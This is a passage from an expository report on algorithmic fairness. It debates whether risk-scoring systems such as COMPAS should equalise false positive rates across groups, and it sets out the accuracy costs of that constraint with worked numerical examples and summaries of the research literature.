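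Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, go further. Their principle covers procedures that aim at a just result but sometimes miss it, as trials do. It uses three variables. J is whatever justifies treating people differently, such as guilt or need. U is the benefit or harm that the procedure hands out. G is a person's socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people deal with each other in many settings, such as race or sex. The principle, fair equality of chances, requires that

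E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = h, J = j)

for any two groups g and h and any value j, where E is the expected value. In other words, equally deserving people must have the same prospects, on average, in every salient group.

Any imperfect procedure will treat some equally deserving people differently. Loi and colleagues accept, for example, that a fair court might acquit innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates, since birth dates are not socially salient. But they would call it unfair to at least some degree if courts convicted 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if race did not cause the difference. They do not try to prove the principle that inequality between groups matters in itself. They rely on intuition and on how well the principle fits judgements about other cases.

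The principle becomes equalised odds when the decision is the benefit or harm and the true outcome justifies it. In other situations it can require something closer to equal precision. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that advises amateur drivers on whether they are safe enough to drive a Formula 1 car. If survival is the only benefit that counts, and only the drivers the company encouraged have a claim to it, those drivers must be equally likely to survive in every group. Loi and colleagues admit that this moral theory is unusual.

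Even in the cases that suit it, the principle supports equalised odds, which requires equal false negative rates as well as equal false positive rates. Anyone who wants only equal false positive rates needs a further reason to disregard the true cases the system misses, and Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, doubts that there is a clear one.

### Thresholds and individual interests

Long agrees that a wrongful flag can be a serious harm. He objects to premise 4 because he thinks the false positive rate doesn't measure the risk that any individual faces.

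An official who has to decide about someone knows only a probability. In Long's account, fairness lies in choosing a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of the people at risk of a mistake. In the simplest version, the official should flag anyone whose probability of being a true case exceeds

(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN),

where each pair of letters stands for the value of a true or false negative or positive. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give an example in which preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone. A true positive is then worth 1 (2 − 1) and a false positive −1, with the other outcomes at zero, so the threshold is 50%.

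Base rates do not appear in the formula. Long thinks a higher threshold for black defendants may be justified if detention harms them more than it harms white defendants, but the justification would be the harm, not the base rate. Equalising false positive rates usually means changing thresholds according to base rates, whatever the people concerned stand to gain or lose. Long overstates this by saying it is always so, since the four-value score from the first section gave groups A and B equal false positive rates at a common cut-off of 0.4, despite their different base rates. The claim does hold for COMPAS.

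Long illustrates the objection with a teacher who marks two sections of a course. Some papers deserve an A and the rest deserve a B, and a B counts as the flag:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| Mistaken B grades | 2 | 4 |
| Share of B grades that are mistaken | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

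Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. If a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, Long argues, then nobody has grounds to complain about the procedure, and so the higher rate isn't enough to make the procedure unfair. Long then supposes that the teacher marked Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, of which three were mistaken. The false positive rate there would be 15%, still well below Section 2's 40%, yet Filbert would now have reason to prefer Section 2.

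The 20% in the example is the chance that a B is a mistake, which is different from the chance that an A paper gets a B. If the teacher were equally likely to misread any A paper, the false positive rates would tend to be equal and precision would differ. For consistent marking to produce the numbers in the table, the example must assume that the A papers in Section 2 look more like B papers than those in Section 1 do. Filbert would gain nothing by moving his own paper to the other section. But a student who knew only that she would hand in a typical A paper from one of the sections would choose Section 1. Loi and colleagues compare the typical members of groups in this sense, so premise 4 can be true of the typical member and false of Filbert.

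Loi and colleagues change Long's example so that the sections become 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. For each religion, two-thirds of the B grades and two-thirds of the A grades are correct. Yet among students who deserve an A, 100 of 102 Buddhists get a B, compared with one of 201 Muslims. It is much harder to tell these Buddhists that they have no complaint. However, the grades contain almost no information beyond the student's religion. A teacher who gave every Buddhist a B and every Muslim an A without reading anything would be right about 402 of the 606 papers, and the teacher in the example is right about 404. Long can therefore condemn the marking as needlessly inaccurate without mentioning false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar abuse by a bank that ignores loan applicants' incomes and credit histories and scores them only by neighbourhood. Such scores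 can be calibrated and still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants.

Long also suggests why premise 3 seems so compelling. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have to leave out 30 of them. A fair lottery would give each person a one-in-five chance of exclusion, and a lottery that gave men worse odds would be plainly unfair. Requiring equal false positive rates looks like requiring the same odds for each group in a lottery. But according to Long, the cases differ because the organisers know who is short enough, while a judge doesn't know which defendants are harmless and so cannot hold a lottery among them.

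### When equalising takes a benefit from the worse-off group

In one of Long's examples, a government uses COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, so being flagged is a benefit. Black defendants have a higher base rate of rearrest and, with a common threshold, a higher false positive rate. Equalising the false positive rates would mean raising the threshold for black defendants or lowering it for white ones, so some white defendants would get cash while equally risky black defendants got none.

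Suppose, using the four-value score, that A is the disadvantaged group and the government pays everyone who scores 0.8, which means 330 people in A and 65 in B. The false positive rates are then 11% in A and 1.6% in B. To bring A's rate down to B's, the government would have to pay only about 49 of the 330 people in A, while still paying all 65 people in B with the same score.

A defender of the criterion can reply that the argument doesn't apply to this case, because Premise 1 concerns harmful flags and an unneeded payment doesn't harm the person who gets it. The error that matters here is failing to pay someone who needed the money. But equalising the rate of that error causes the same problem. The payments miss 34% of the true cases in A and 74% of those in B. To bring B's rate down to A's, the government would have to pay about 200 of the 245 people in B who score 0.4, while paying none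 of the 90 people in A with the same score.

Loi and colleagues accept this kind of result. In their example, a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early, and more black children than white children are at risk. Their principle then requires equalised odds, so the white children who receive cash will be less likely, on average, to have left school without it than the black children who receive it. Among the children the city turns down, black children will be more likely to leave than white children. Loi and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive, but point out that violating either equalised odds or its rival is counterintuitive too.

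### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute the gaps to what they call infra-marginality, an idea they trace to Ian Ayres's 2002 work on racial disparities in policing. The marginal people are those at the threshold. With a common threshold, the least risky person a court detains is equally risky in every group, and Corbett-Davies and Goel regard this as holding everyone to the same standard. But the false positive rate also depends on people far from the threshold. If one group has more people well above it and another has more people well below it, their false positive rates will usually differ even though the court applied the same threshold to both. Removing the difference often means treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members of another as low-risk.

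Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a case with nothing else going on. Each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor reads the label, uses it as the risk score and flags everyone whose label is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

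| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 12 with coins labelled 0.75 (9 land heads) | 10 with coins labelled 0.6 (6 land heads) |
| People not flagged | 8 with coins labelled 0.125 (1 lands heads) | 10 with coins labelled 0.4 (4 land heads) |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

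The predictor ignores which room people are in, uses the only relevant fact about each person and makes the best possible predictions, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equal false positive rates, and satisfies only calibration within groups. Hellman's ratio also differs, at 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems cannot explain these violations, which occur because the coins in Room B are harder to predict.

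Hedden admits that the example is unrealistic, but one fair system that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require it. He adds that the example doesn't depend on coins. If a calibrated score predicted loan defaults, and borrowers went to the two rooms at random, the same gaps could appear without being unfair to anyone in either room.

Loi and colleagues object that the rooms, like Long's course sections, are not socially salient groups. They argue that a predictor can be fair despite a gap between two rooms, but that a gap between two races may still be unfair. They also limit their claim to robust associations, which excludes the gap between the rooms because it comes from a single random draw and would average out to zero over many draws. *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden by Viganò and co-authors, argues that morally different types of prediction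 need different fairness constraints (summarised by co-author Hertweck, 2023).

Hedden's example refutes the claim that every gap in false positive rates is unfair, but under his own definition of unfairness, it leaves open whether a gap between black and white defendants is. He asks whether a system is unfair to people "in virtue of" their group, and allows that this could include cases where group membership causes some other trait that leads to worse treatment. The rooms in his example have no effect on the coins, but he acknowledges that race influences both how people behave and which of their features go into a prediction.

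In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) tries to close that gap with an example involving a salient group. As Loi and colleagues describe his case, an algorithm is biased against young people, and one ethnic group has a higher false positive rate only because more of its members are young. Beigang considers the algorithm fair to the ethnic group, while Loi and colleagues consider it unfair even though the cause is an age bias. Neither side has an argument that would persuade the other, because they disagree about whether a group can have a complaint when its members suffer more for a reason other than belonging to it.

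### Changing the rate by changing who is counted

Hellman concedes another weakness of error rates, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, she notes, one would hope the courts would let nearly all of them go. The balance of errors would then be quite different from the balance among people the police had good reason to arrest, even if the courts applied the same standard of proof to both groups. Error rates depend on who enters the system as well as how it treats them.

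This makes the false positive rate easy to manipulate. In the Broward County data, COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested and 349 of the 1,488 white ones. Suppose the police arrested about 1,640 more black residents who posed no risk, and the courts released them with low scores. The false positive rate for black defendants would fall from 44.9% to 23.5%, the same as for white defendants. The same 805 people would still be wrongly flagged, and another 1,640 would have been arrested needlessly. Conversely, if the police stopped arresting black people for trivial offences, the false positive rate for black defendants would probably rise, although nobody would be worse off.

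This is a problem for premise 4, because a person's chance of a wrongful flag can't have halved if the system would have treated that person identically before and after. A defender of the premise could fix the denominator in advance, for instance by counting every law-abiding resident instead of every law-abiding defendant. This would prevent the manipulation, but the resulting rate would measure policing and the courts together, so it could not show whether the score was at fault. Precision can be manipulated too, since an agency can raise it by adding obvious true cases and flagging them all.

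### Gaps as evidence

Hedden and Long allow that unequal false positive rates can be a sign that something is wrong. Hellman bases her defence on this, and gives two reasons to be suspicious when the disadvantaged group fares worse.

One problem is that the outcome data may be biased. Suppose the police rearrest 54% of the people with a certain score in each racial group, but catch nine in ten black reoffenders and only six in ten white ones. The score is calibrated for rearrest. But if everyone rearrested did reoffend, 60% of the black defendants with that score reoffend, compared with 90% of the white defendants. Calibration would then hide that a common threshold holds black defendants to a harsher standard. Long agrees that COMPAS probably has a problem of this kind.

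But the false positive rate is calculated from the same records. In this example, 46 of every 100 people with that score would appear as false positives in the arrest data for each group, when the true numbers are 40 and 10. Equalising the recorded rates wouldn't correct these errors. Long would correct the score instead, and Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers think are less prone to this bias.

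Hellman's other reason, which she calls compounding injustice, applies even to perfect data. If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts past abuse against them uses one injustice to justify further harm. The same goes for black defendants who left school early because their schools were bad. This is a serious objection to the use of such scores, but it is not specific to false positives. A prisoner who suffered abuse and later reoffends can make the same complaint, which equal false positive rates would not address.

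A gap is also weak evidence if it appears almost everywhere. Long warns that if unequal false positive rates count as bias, virtually every predictive system is biased and the word is uninformative. Hedden adds that the strength of the evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. Hellman answers that the gap shows how much a difference in base rates harms actual people, which makes it worth spending more to check the data. She would also make the consequences of a flag less severe and let algorithms use race to determine which other facts are predictive. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones. She does not propose equalising the rates through separate cut-offs, which she thinks American law forbids.

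Long accepts that high false positive rates can do harm of their own. When courts needlessly detain a large share of a community, each further mistake may do more damage than the last, and outsiders may draw hostile conclusions about everyone in it. He would count these effects as part of the harm of a false positive, which could justify a higher threshold for that community. A higher threshold could narrow the gap between the groups' false positive rates, but there is no reason to expect that the threshold justified by the harm would make the rates equal.

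### What each side has to give up

The critics can keep premises 1 and 2. Long rejects premise 4, and Hedden rejects premise 3 if it condemns even differences between groups that group membership does nothing to explain. Corbett-Davies and Goel would replace premise 3 with a requirement to treat people of similar risk similarly. All of them must accept that a procedure can be fair even if harmless people in one group suffer its mistakes much more often than harmless people in another.

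Some critics answer that the group may gain overall. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that much violent crime happens within communities, so a common threshold may serve each community best. Hellman rejects a similar argument by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. She imagines an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Other men who never took the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make it fair to the men who took it. Her example supports premise 2, because each person has their own claim not to be wrongly flagged, and a benefit to someone else of the same race doesn't satisfy that claim.

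Taken strictly, though, premise 2 requires more than equal rates between groups. If every harmless person has an equal claim, each should have the same chance of being flagged. Loi and colleagues discuss this stronger idea, which comes from the philosopher John Broome, and reject it as a basis for group criteria. A system can have equal false positive rates and still always flag some harmless people and never flag others, as long as the group averages match. Loi and colleagues therefore have to read premise 2 as a claim to equal average prospects across salient groups, and premise 4 as a statement about a typical member. They also have to give up the principle that equally risky people should be treated equally. A court or agency that adopts equal false positive rates as a binding rule, rather than a warning sign, takes on the same commitments.

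## What the constraint costs in accuracy

An agency that requires equal false positive rates has to change some of its decisions, unless the rates already match. How much accuracy it loses depends on which people receive a different decision. Suppose groups A and B again have 1,000 people each and base rates of 40% and 20%, but the risk score now takes three values. The score is calibrated, so in each group 60% of the people who score 0.6 are true cases.

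| Score | People in A (true cases) | People in B (true cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 (180) | 50 (45) |
| 0.6 | 280 (168) | 120 (72) |
| 0.1 | 520 (52) | 830 (83) |

An agency makes the fewest mistakes by flagging everyone who is more likely than not to be a true case, which here means everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9. It then wrongly flags 132 of A's 600 non-cases (22%) and 53 of B's 800 (6.6%). It decides correctly for 1,680 of the 2,000 people, an accuracy of 84%.

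### Two ways to close the gap

To bring A's false positive rate down to 6.6%, the agency can wrongly flag only about 40 people in A. Its best option is to keep flagging all 200 people who score 0.9 but only about 49 of the 280 who score 0.6. It then wrongly flags 92 fewer people but misses 138 more true cases.

To bring B's false positive rate up to 22% instead, the agency has to flag 123 more of B's non-cases. It already flags everyone in B who scores 0.6 or more, so it has to start flagging people who score 0.1. Flagging 137 of them catches only 14 true cases.

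| Rule | FPR (A, B) | Non-cases flagged (A, B) | True cases missed (A, B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.6 | 22%, 6.6% | 132, 53 | 52, 83 | 84.0% |
| Fewer flags in A | 6.6%, 6.6% | 40, 53 | 190, 83 | 81.7% |
| More flags in B | 22%, 22% | 132, 176 | 52, 69 | 78.5% |

Reducing flags in A changes more decisions than adding flags in the other group (231 against 137), but it adds fewer mistakes (46 against 109) because the people affected have borderline scores. If the agency stops flagging someone who scores 0.6, the chance of a mistake about that person rises from 40% to 60%. If it starts flagging someone who scores 0.1, the chance rises from 10% to 90%.

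The two ways of equalizing the rates also harm different people. When the agency flags fewer people in A, it misses more true cases, and those cases go on to harm others. If the victims mostly live in the same community, they too belong to A, where the share of true cases that the agency catches drops from 87% to 52%. People in B who score 0.6 can also object, since the agency flags all of them but fewer than one-fifth of the people in A with the same score. When the agency instead flags more people in B, it flags 123 more harmless people, and no harmless person in A is better off.

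Flagging more people in B is the worse way to equalise the rates if both kinds of mistake count equally, but the better way if missing a true case is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false flag. (If it is more than nine times as bad, the agency should flag everybody, which makes both rates 100%.) The lowest estimate that Chouldechova cites for missed reoffenders is 2.6 times. A court that accepted this estimate and wanted to meet the constraint with the least harm from mistakes would detain more harmless people in B. The criterion allows this, so a court that wants to rule it out needs a second condition, for instance that no group's rate may rise.

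### Why separate thresholds do best

The agency could equalise the rates in many other ways, such as releasing people in A at random regardless of their scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that none of these ways does better than setting a separate score threshold for each group. They judge a rule by counting the violent crimes it prevents and subtracting a fixed amount, between 0 and 1 crimes, for each person detained.

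The proof works by swapping people within a group. A rule that is not a threshold flags some people while leaving others in the same group with higher risk unflagged. Suppose it flags people who score 0.1 and not people who score 0.6. The agency can release four people who score 0.1, of whom 3.6 are non-cases on average, and flag nine who score 0.6, of whom 3.6 are also non-cases. The false positive rate stays the same, but the agency now catches 5.4 true cases instead of 0.4. It detains five more people and catches five more true cases, so the rule has improved. The agency can repeat such swaps until every flagged person in the group has a higher risk than every unflagged one, which makes the rule a threshold. Because each swap leaves the false positive rate unchanged, the proof also works when the constraint has a tolerance.

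This determines the form of the best rule but not which thresholds to use. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), a rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does better on fairness or performance without doing worse on the other. All Pareto-optimal rules use group-specific thresholds, but many rules that use such thresholds are not Pareto-optimal. In the example, raising B's false positive rate to 22% equalizes the two groups' rates, as lowering A's to 6.6% does, but with lower accuracy. The paper's procedure for finding Pareto-optimal rules is to try a grid of thresholds for each group and discard every combination that another one beats.

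The result requires the agency to use group membership when it decides. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that race-specific thresholds would trigger "strict scrutiny" in American courts, the most demanding standard of review under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. As an alternative, they suggest raising the threshold for everyone. With a single threshold of 0.9, the false positive rates in the example fall to 3.3% in A and 0.6% in B, a gap that would satisfy a tolerance of five percentage points. But accuracy falls to 80%, whereas separate thresholds could meet the same tolerance with an accuracy of 82.4%. Harmless people in A also become more than five times as likely as those in B to be flagged, up from about three times.

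### Randomising at the cut-off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that scores vary continuously. When many people share a score, a plain threshold may not produce exactly the target false positive rate. In the example, a threshold in A can produce a rate of 22% or 3.3%, but nothing in between.

Hardt and colleagues fill such gaps by choosing at random between two thresholds. For each person in A, the agency would use a cut-off of 0.6 with a probability of 17.6% and a cut-off of 0.9 otherwise. It would flag everyone who scores 0.9 and no one who scores 0.1, so the random choice affects only people who score 0.6.

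A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Choosing at random between two thresholds reaches any point on the straight line between them. To have equal false positive rates, the two groups need only be at the same horizontal position on their curves, so the agency doesn't have to randomise if the score is continuous. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point. If the curves don't meet anywhere useful, the agency has to make decisions in one group worse on purpose. In the three-score example the curves do meet, and the most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds has a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 49% in both groups. Its accuracy is 81.1%, only 0.6 percentage points below the most accurate rule that equalises false positive rates alone.

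Methods like this are called post-processing, because they adjust the output of a finished model. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first pick the best pair of error rates for each group from those its ROC curve allows, rather than searching for thresholds. Equal false positive rates with a tolerance is a linear constraint on these rates, so a standard optimisation method can find the best targets. They then randomise between thresholds to hit the targets while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. On the COMPAS data and American census incomes, they satisfied approximate versions of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, with a loss of accuracy close to the smallest possible. This is a harder test than equal false positive rates alone, but the method satisfies the three criteria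 only approximately because their exact versions conflict.

### Training under a constraint

An operator can also build the constraint into the training of the model. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, give a recent method of this kind. Applied to false positive rates, it would minimise

prediction error + λ × (gap in false positive rates − γ),

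where γ is the tolerance and λ is a penalty that changes during training. The method alternates between two steps. One adjusts the model to make the whole expression smaller. The other raises λ if the gap is larger than the tolerance and lowers it, though never below zero, if the gap is smaller. A model that keeps breaking the constraint therefore faces a growing penalty, and one that satisfies it comfortably can concentrate on accuracy.

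A yes-or-no flag jumps from one value to the other as the model changes, which gives the training method no direction in which to improve. Yaghini and colleagues replace the flags with probabilities that change smoothly. They also add random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data. Their experiments covered demographic parity, false negative rates and equalised odds. Unlike with many earlier methods, the operator sets the largest permitted gap directly instead of guessing which penalty will produce it.

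Constrained training can also produce a model that makes decisions without using anyone's group as an input. Such a model is usually somewhat less accurate, because it can distinguish the groups only through other features that differ between them.

### What determines the size of the cost

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive the best rule in this situation. They study demographic parity and equal opportunity, which becomes equal false positive rates if true cases and non-cases are swapped. When the group is unknown, the best threshold varies slightly from person to person, depending on how likely someone with their features is to belong to each group. When the group is known, the best rule uses one threshold per group.

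They also derive a formula for the cost. For each person whose decision the constraint changes, take the distance between that person's risk and the threshold the agency would otherwise use, and average this over the whole population. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the distance is 0.1 for someone who scores 0.6 and 0.4 for someone who scores 0.1. (If both kinds of mistake count equally, doubling the result gives the loss of accuracy.)

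The formula implies that the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly when many people are close to the threshold, and much more when the agency has to change decisions about people far from it. Menon and Williamson describe this in terms of "alignment". If the features that predict the outcome also predict the group, a rule that uses them will treat the groups very differently, and correcting it will reduce accuracy more. If the outcome and the group depend on unrelated features, the ordinary rule may already be fair enough, in which case the constraint does not reduce accuracy.

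They also prove that each further step of equal size towards equality loses at least as much accuracy as the one before, provided that fairness is measured by the difference between two rates and not by their ratio. An agency with a continuous score would start by changing decisions for the people nearest the threshold, which loses little accuracy, and would lose the most closing the last few points of the gap. Tolerating a small gap can therefore avoid a large part of the total loss. It avoids less in the three-score example, where everyone whose decision changes has the same score of 0.6, so each point of tolerance preserves the same 0.15 points of accuracy.

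### A large cost in bail decisions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss in accuracy for 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County. Each defendant had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest. The researchers trained their own risk model, which did not use race and predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated the exercise on 100 random splits of the data, choosing the thresholds on 70% of the defendants and testing them on the rest.

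A single threshold would have detained 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones. Equalising these rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. Of the people then detained, 14% would have been low risk, meaning that the single threshold would have released them. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the court would have detained about 42 lower-risk people in place of 42 higher-risk ones. Under demographic parity, violent crime would have risen by an estimated 9%, and 17% of detainees would have been low risk.

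Keeping detention at 30% affects these figures because the court must then use both methods from the three-score example at once, detaining fewer people in one group and more in the other. If the agency in that example still had to flag 650 people, the common false positive rate would be about 16%, and 13% of the people it flagged would have a score of only 0.1. It would miss 43 more true cases, an increase of about a third. A court that could reduce detention overall would instead trade more crime for fewer innocent people in jail. The 7% estimate also covers only crimes that lead to arrest, and it weights all violent crimes equally.

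### A negligible cost in public services

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied four programmes with too few resources to help everyone:

| Programme | Whom the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | race and ethnicity |
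| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | buildings at risk of serious violations | richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support in El Salvador | 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out | pupils over the usual age for their year and others |
| Crowdfunding for American schools | 1,000 projects at risk of missing their target | poorer schools and others |

Three of these came from work with public agencies, and the crowdfunding study used public data. In each, Rodolfa and colleagues chose group-specific thresholds on one set of records and tested them on a later one, as an agency would have to do in practice. Without adjustment, the share of true cases that the models found was between 50% and 250% higher in the favoured group. The group-specific thresholds greatly reduced these gaps, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

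These results are only indirect evidence about equal false positive rates, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall (the true positive rate). They chose recall because these programmes help the people they select, so the worst mistake is to miss someone who needs help. They recommend looking at false positives when a decision is punitive, as in bail.

Their explanation for the small loss of accuracy may not apply to false positives either. They think short lists help, because most people near the cut-off are then likely to be true cases, so a small change to the list changes the true positive rate a lot. For the same reason, it hardly changes the false positive rate. If the agency in the three-score example stops flagging ten people in A who score 0.9, A's true positive rate falls by 2.25 percentage points and its false positive rate by only 0.17. But short lists tend to have small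 gaps in false positive rates to begin with, at least in percentage points, so the total loss of accuracy could still be small.

Rodolfa and colleagues expect bigger trade-offs where resources are less scarce, which could explain part of the difference from Broward County. The El Salvador programme selected about 3% of pupils, while the bail rules detained 30% of defendants. The choice of measure may explain another part. In the three-score example with 650 flags, the same change can be described as missing a third more true cases or as a fall in precision from 72% to 65%. Neither study shows whether fairness generally reduces accuracy by a lot or a little, so an agency would need to test this on its own data, using the error rate it plans to equalise.

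### Better data and slack in the model

Some of the cost depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose new information divides the 280 people in A who score 0.6 into 140 who score 0.9 and 140 who score 0.3. With the threshold still at 0.5, A's false positive rate falls from 22% to 5.7%, within a point of B's 6.6%, and overall accuracy rises to 86.8%. The agency has nearly equalised the rates without a constraint. This fits Elzayn and Goldin's finding that more accurate predictions leave less total unfairness to distribute.

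Better data doesn't always narrow this gap, however. If the agency had found the same information about B's 120 people who score 0.6, but not about A's, B's rate would have fallen to 1.4% and the gap would have grown to more than 20 points. Hardt and colleagues argue that a fairness constraint gives the decision-maker a reason to collect the right data. When the model predicts badly for one group, that group suffers the mistakes, and the constraint makes the decision-maker lose accuracy too. The decision-maker can regain that accuracy only by predicting better for that group.

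An agency may also be using a model that falls short of the best possible rule. The theoretical trade-off applies to the best possible rules, so a weaker model can become fairer and more accurate at the same time. The model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained used fewer than ten pieces of information about each defendant and slightly outperformed COMPAS, which suggests that real systems have room for this kind of improvement.

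### When the constraint corrects biased records

A constraint can even improve accuracy if the training records are wrong about one group. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this for a simple model of bias in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Their positive decision is a benefit, so their "equal opportunity" is what this report calls equal false positive rates.

Suppose group A has 1,200 people and group B has 400, and half of each group are true cases. The best possible rule flags half of each group and is correct for 80% of the people it flags and 80% of those it doesn't. But in group B, the records wrongly list half of the non-cases as true cases, perhaps because the police arrested innocent people.

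| People in B | True cases | Non-cases | Listed as true cases | Listed as non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best rule flags | 160 | 40 | 180 | 20 |
| The best rule does not flag | 40 | 160 | 120 | 80 |

Without the constraint, a model trained on these records would learn to flag everyone in B, because most of the people in B whom the best rule doesn't flag are still recorded as true cases. Its real accuracy across both groups would be 72.5%. If false positive rates must be equal, a model that flags everyone in B must also flag everyone in A. That would produce far too many errors, because A's records are accurate and three times as numerous. The model would therefore learn the best rule instead, with a real accuracy of 80%.

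The constraint raises accuracy by 7.5 points but, measured against the recorded outcomes, it appears to lower accuracy from 78.75% to 76.25%.

The constraint works here because the errors in the records affect non-cases at random. The 100 people in B whom the records still list as non-cases are therefore typical of all 200 actual non-cases there, and the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Equalised odds, which also requires equal true positive rates, would reject this rule. The records list 300 people in B as cases, 100 of them wrongly, so the rule's recorded true positive rate is 60% in B and 80% in A.

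Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal false positive rates can recover the best rule from any amount of this bias short of total, as long as B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. This also works if some members of B are missing from the records, provided that their chance of being missing depends only on whether they are true cases. Reweighting the data can correct either problem alone but may fail when both occur.

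But the proof assumes that the most accurate rule already has equal false positive rates in the true data, which follows in their model from equal base rates and equally accurate predictions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to many more kinds of data and rules, but still requires the most accurate rule to be fair. In the three-score example the most accurate rule isn't fair, so the constraint would lower real accuracy even if the records were perfect.

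Blum and Stangl's method requires the people recorded as non-offenders to be typical non-offenders, which they are not if the police miss some offenders. Equal false positive rates can therefore correct for false accusations in one group, but not in general for crimes that the police failed to detect in another.

### Estimating the frontier

The best available combinations of fairness and accuracy form a line or surface called the fairness-accuracy frontier. An agency that knows its frontier can tell whether it could improve the accuracy or fairness of its current rule without making the other worse. This matters in American employment law, under which an employer may not use a selection method that disadvantages a protected group if another would serve its legitimate needs with less harm to that group. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*,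 show how to estimate the frontier from a limited sample and how to test statistically whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Their method measures fairness and accuracy on the same scale. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, allow the scales to differ and also cover data in which some outcomes are missing. They compare rules on three quantities: the errors in each of the two groups and the gap between the groups on the chosen measure of fairness. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. The constraint of equal false positive rates doesn't quite fit their definitions, because they average over everyone in a group. False flags would count as a share of all the group's members, while a false positive rate counts them as a share of its non-cases.

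A policymaker who values fairness may have to choose a rule that is less accurate for one group and no more accurate for the other, and a single figure for accuracy hides this. In the three-score example, when the agency flags fewer people in A, accuracy in A falls from 81.6% to 77%, while accuracy in B stays at 86.4%. Fewer harmless people in A are flagged, but the agency makes more mistakes about A as a whole.

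All of these calculations become less certain when the agency has to estimate risks from a sample. Jiang and Dobriban warn that group-specific thresholds can be very sensitive to noise when data are scarce. Rodolfa and colleagues had this problem in Kansas when they chose the best model separately for each ethnic group. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the records, and the model that looked best for them often did worse on later data, which left larger gaps between groups than a single model with separate thresholds did. If a system has to learn the risks while it is already making decisions, its early mistakes add a further loss, which researchers measure as regret.

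Even a rule that satisfies the constraint will seldom produce equal false positive rates in a single batch of decisions. If the agency in the three-score example set both rates at 6.6% and applied its rule to 1,000 new people from each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of one or two percentage points. About one time in 20, the gap would exceed 2.6 points. An auditor who tolerated a gap of only one point would regularly fail such a rule.

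## What "equal" can mean when decisions are repeated

In a single batch of decisions, each group has one false positive rate. When an agency makes decisions for years and may judge the same person many times, it could equalize at least four different quantities.

| Reading | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Per round | an innocent person's chance of a flag at each decision |
| Pooled | all wrongful flags so far, divided by all decisions about innocent people |
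| Per person | an innocent person's chance of at least one wrongful flag over the whole period |
| End of chain | the share of innocent people whom the last of several linked decisions flags |

A round may consist of one person, in which case the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%. The per-round reading therefore has to apply to the chances of being flagged under the current rule, not to the actual flags.

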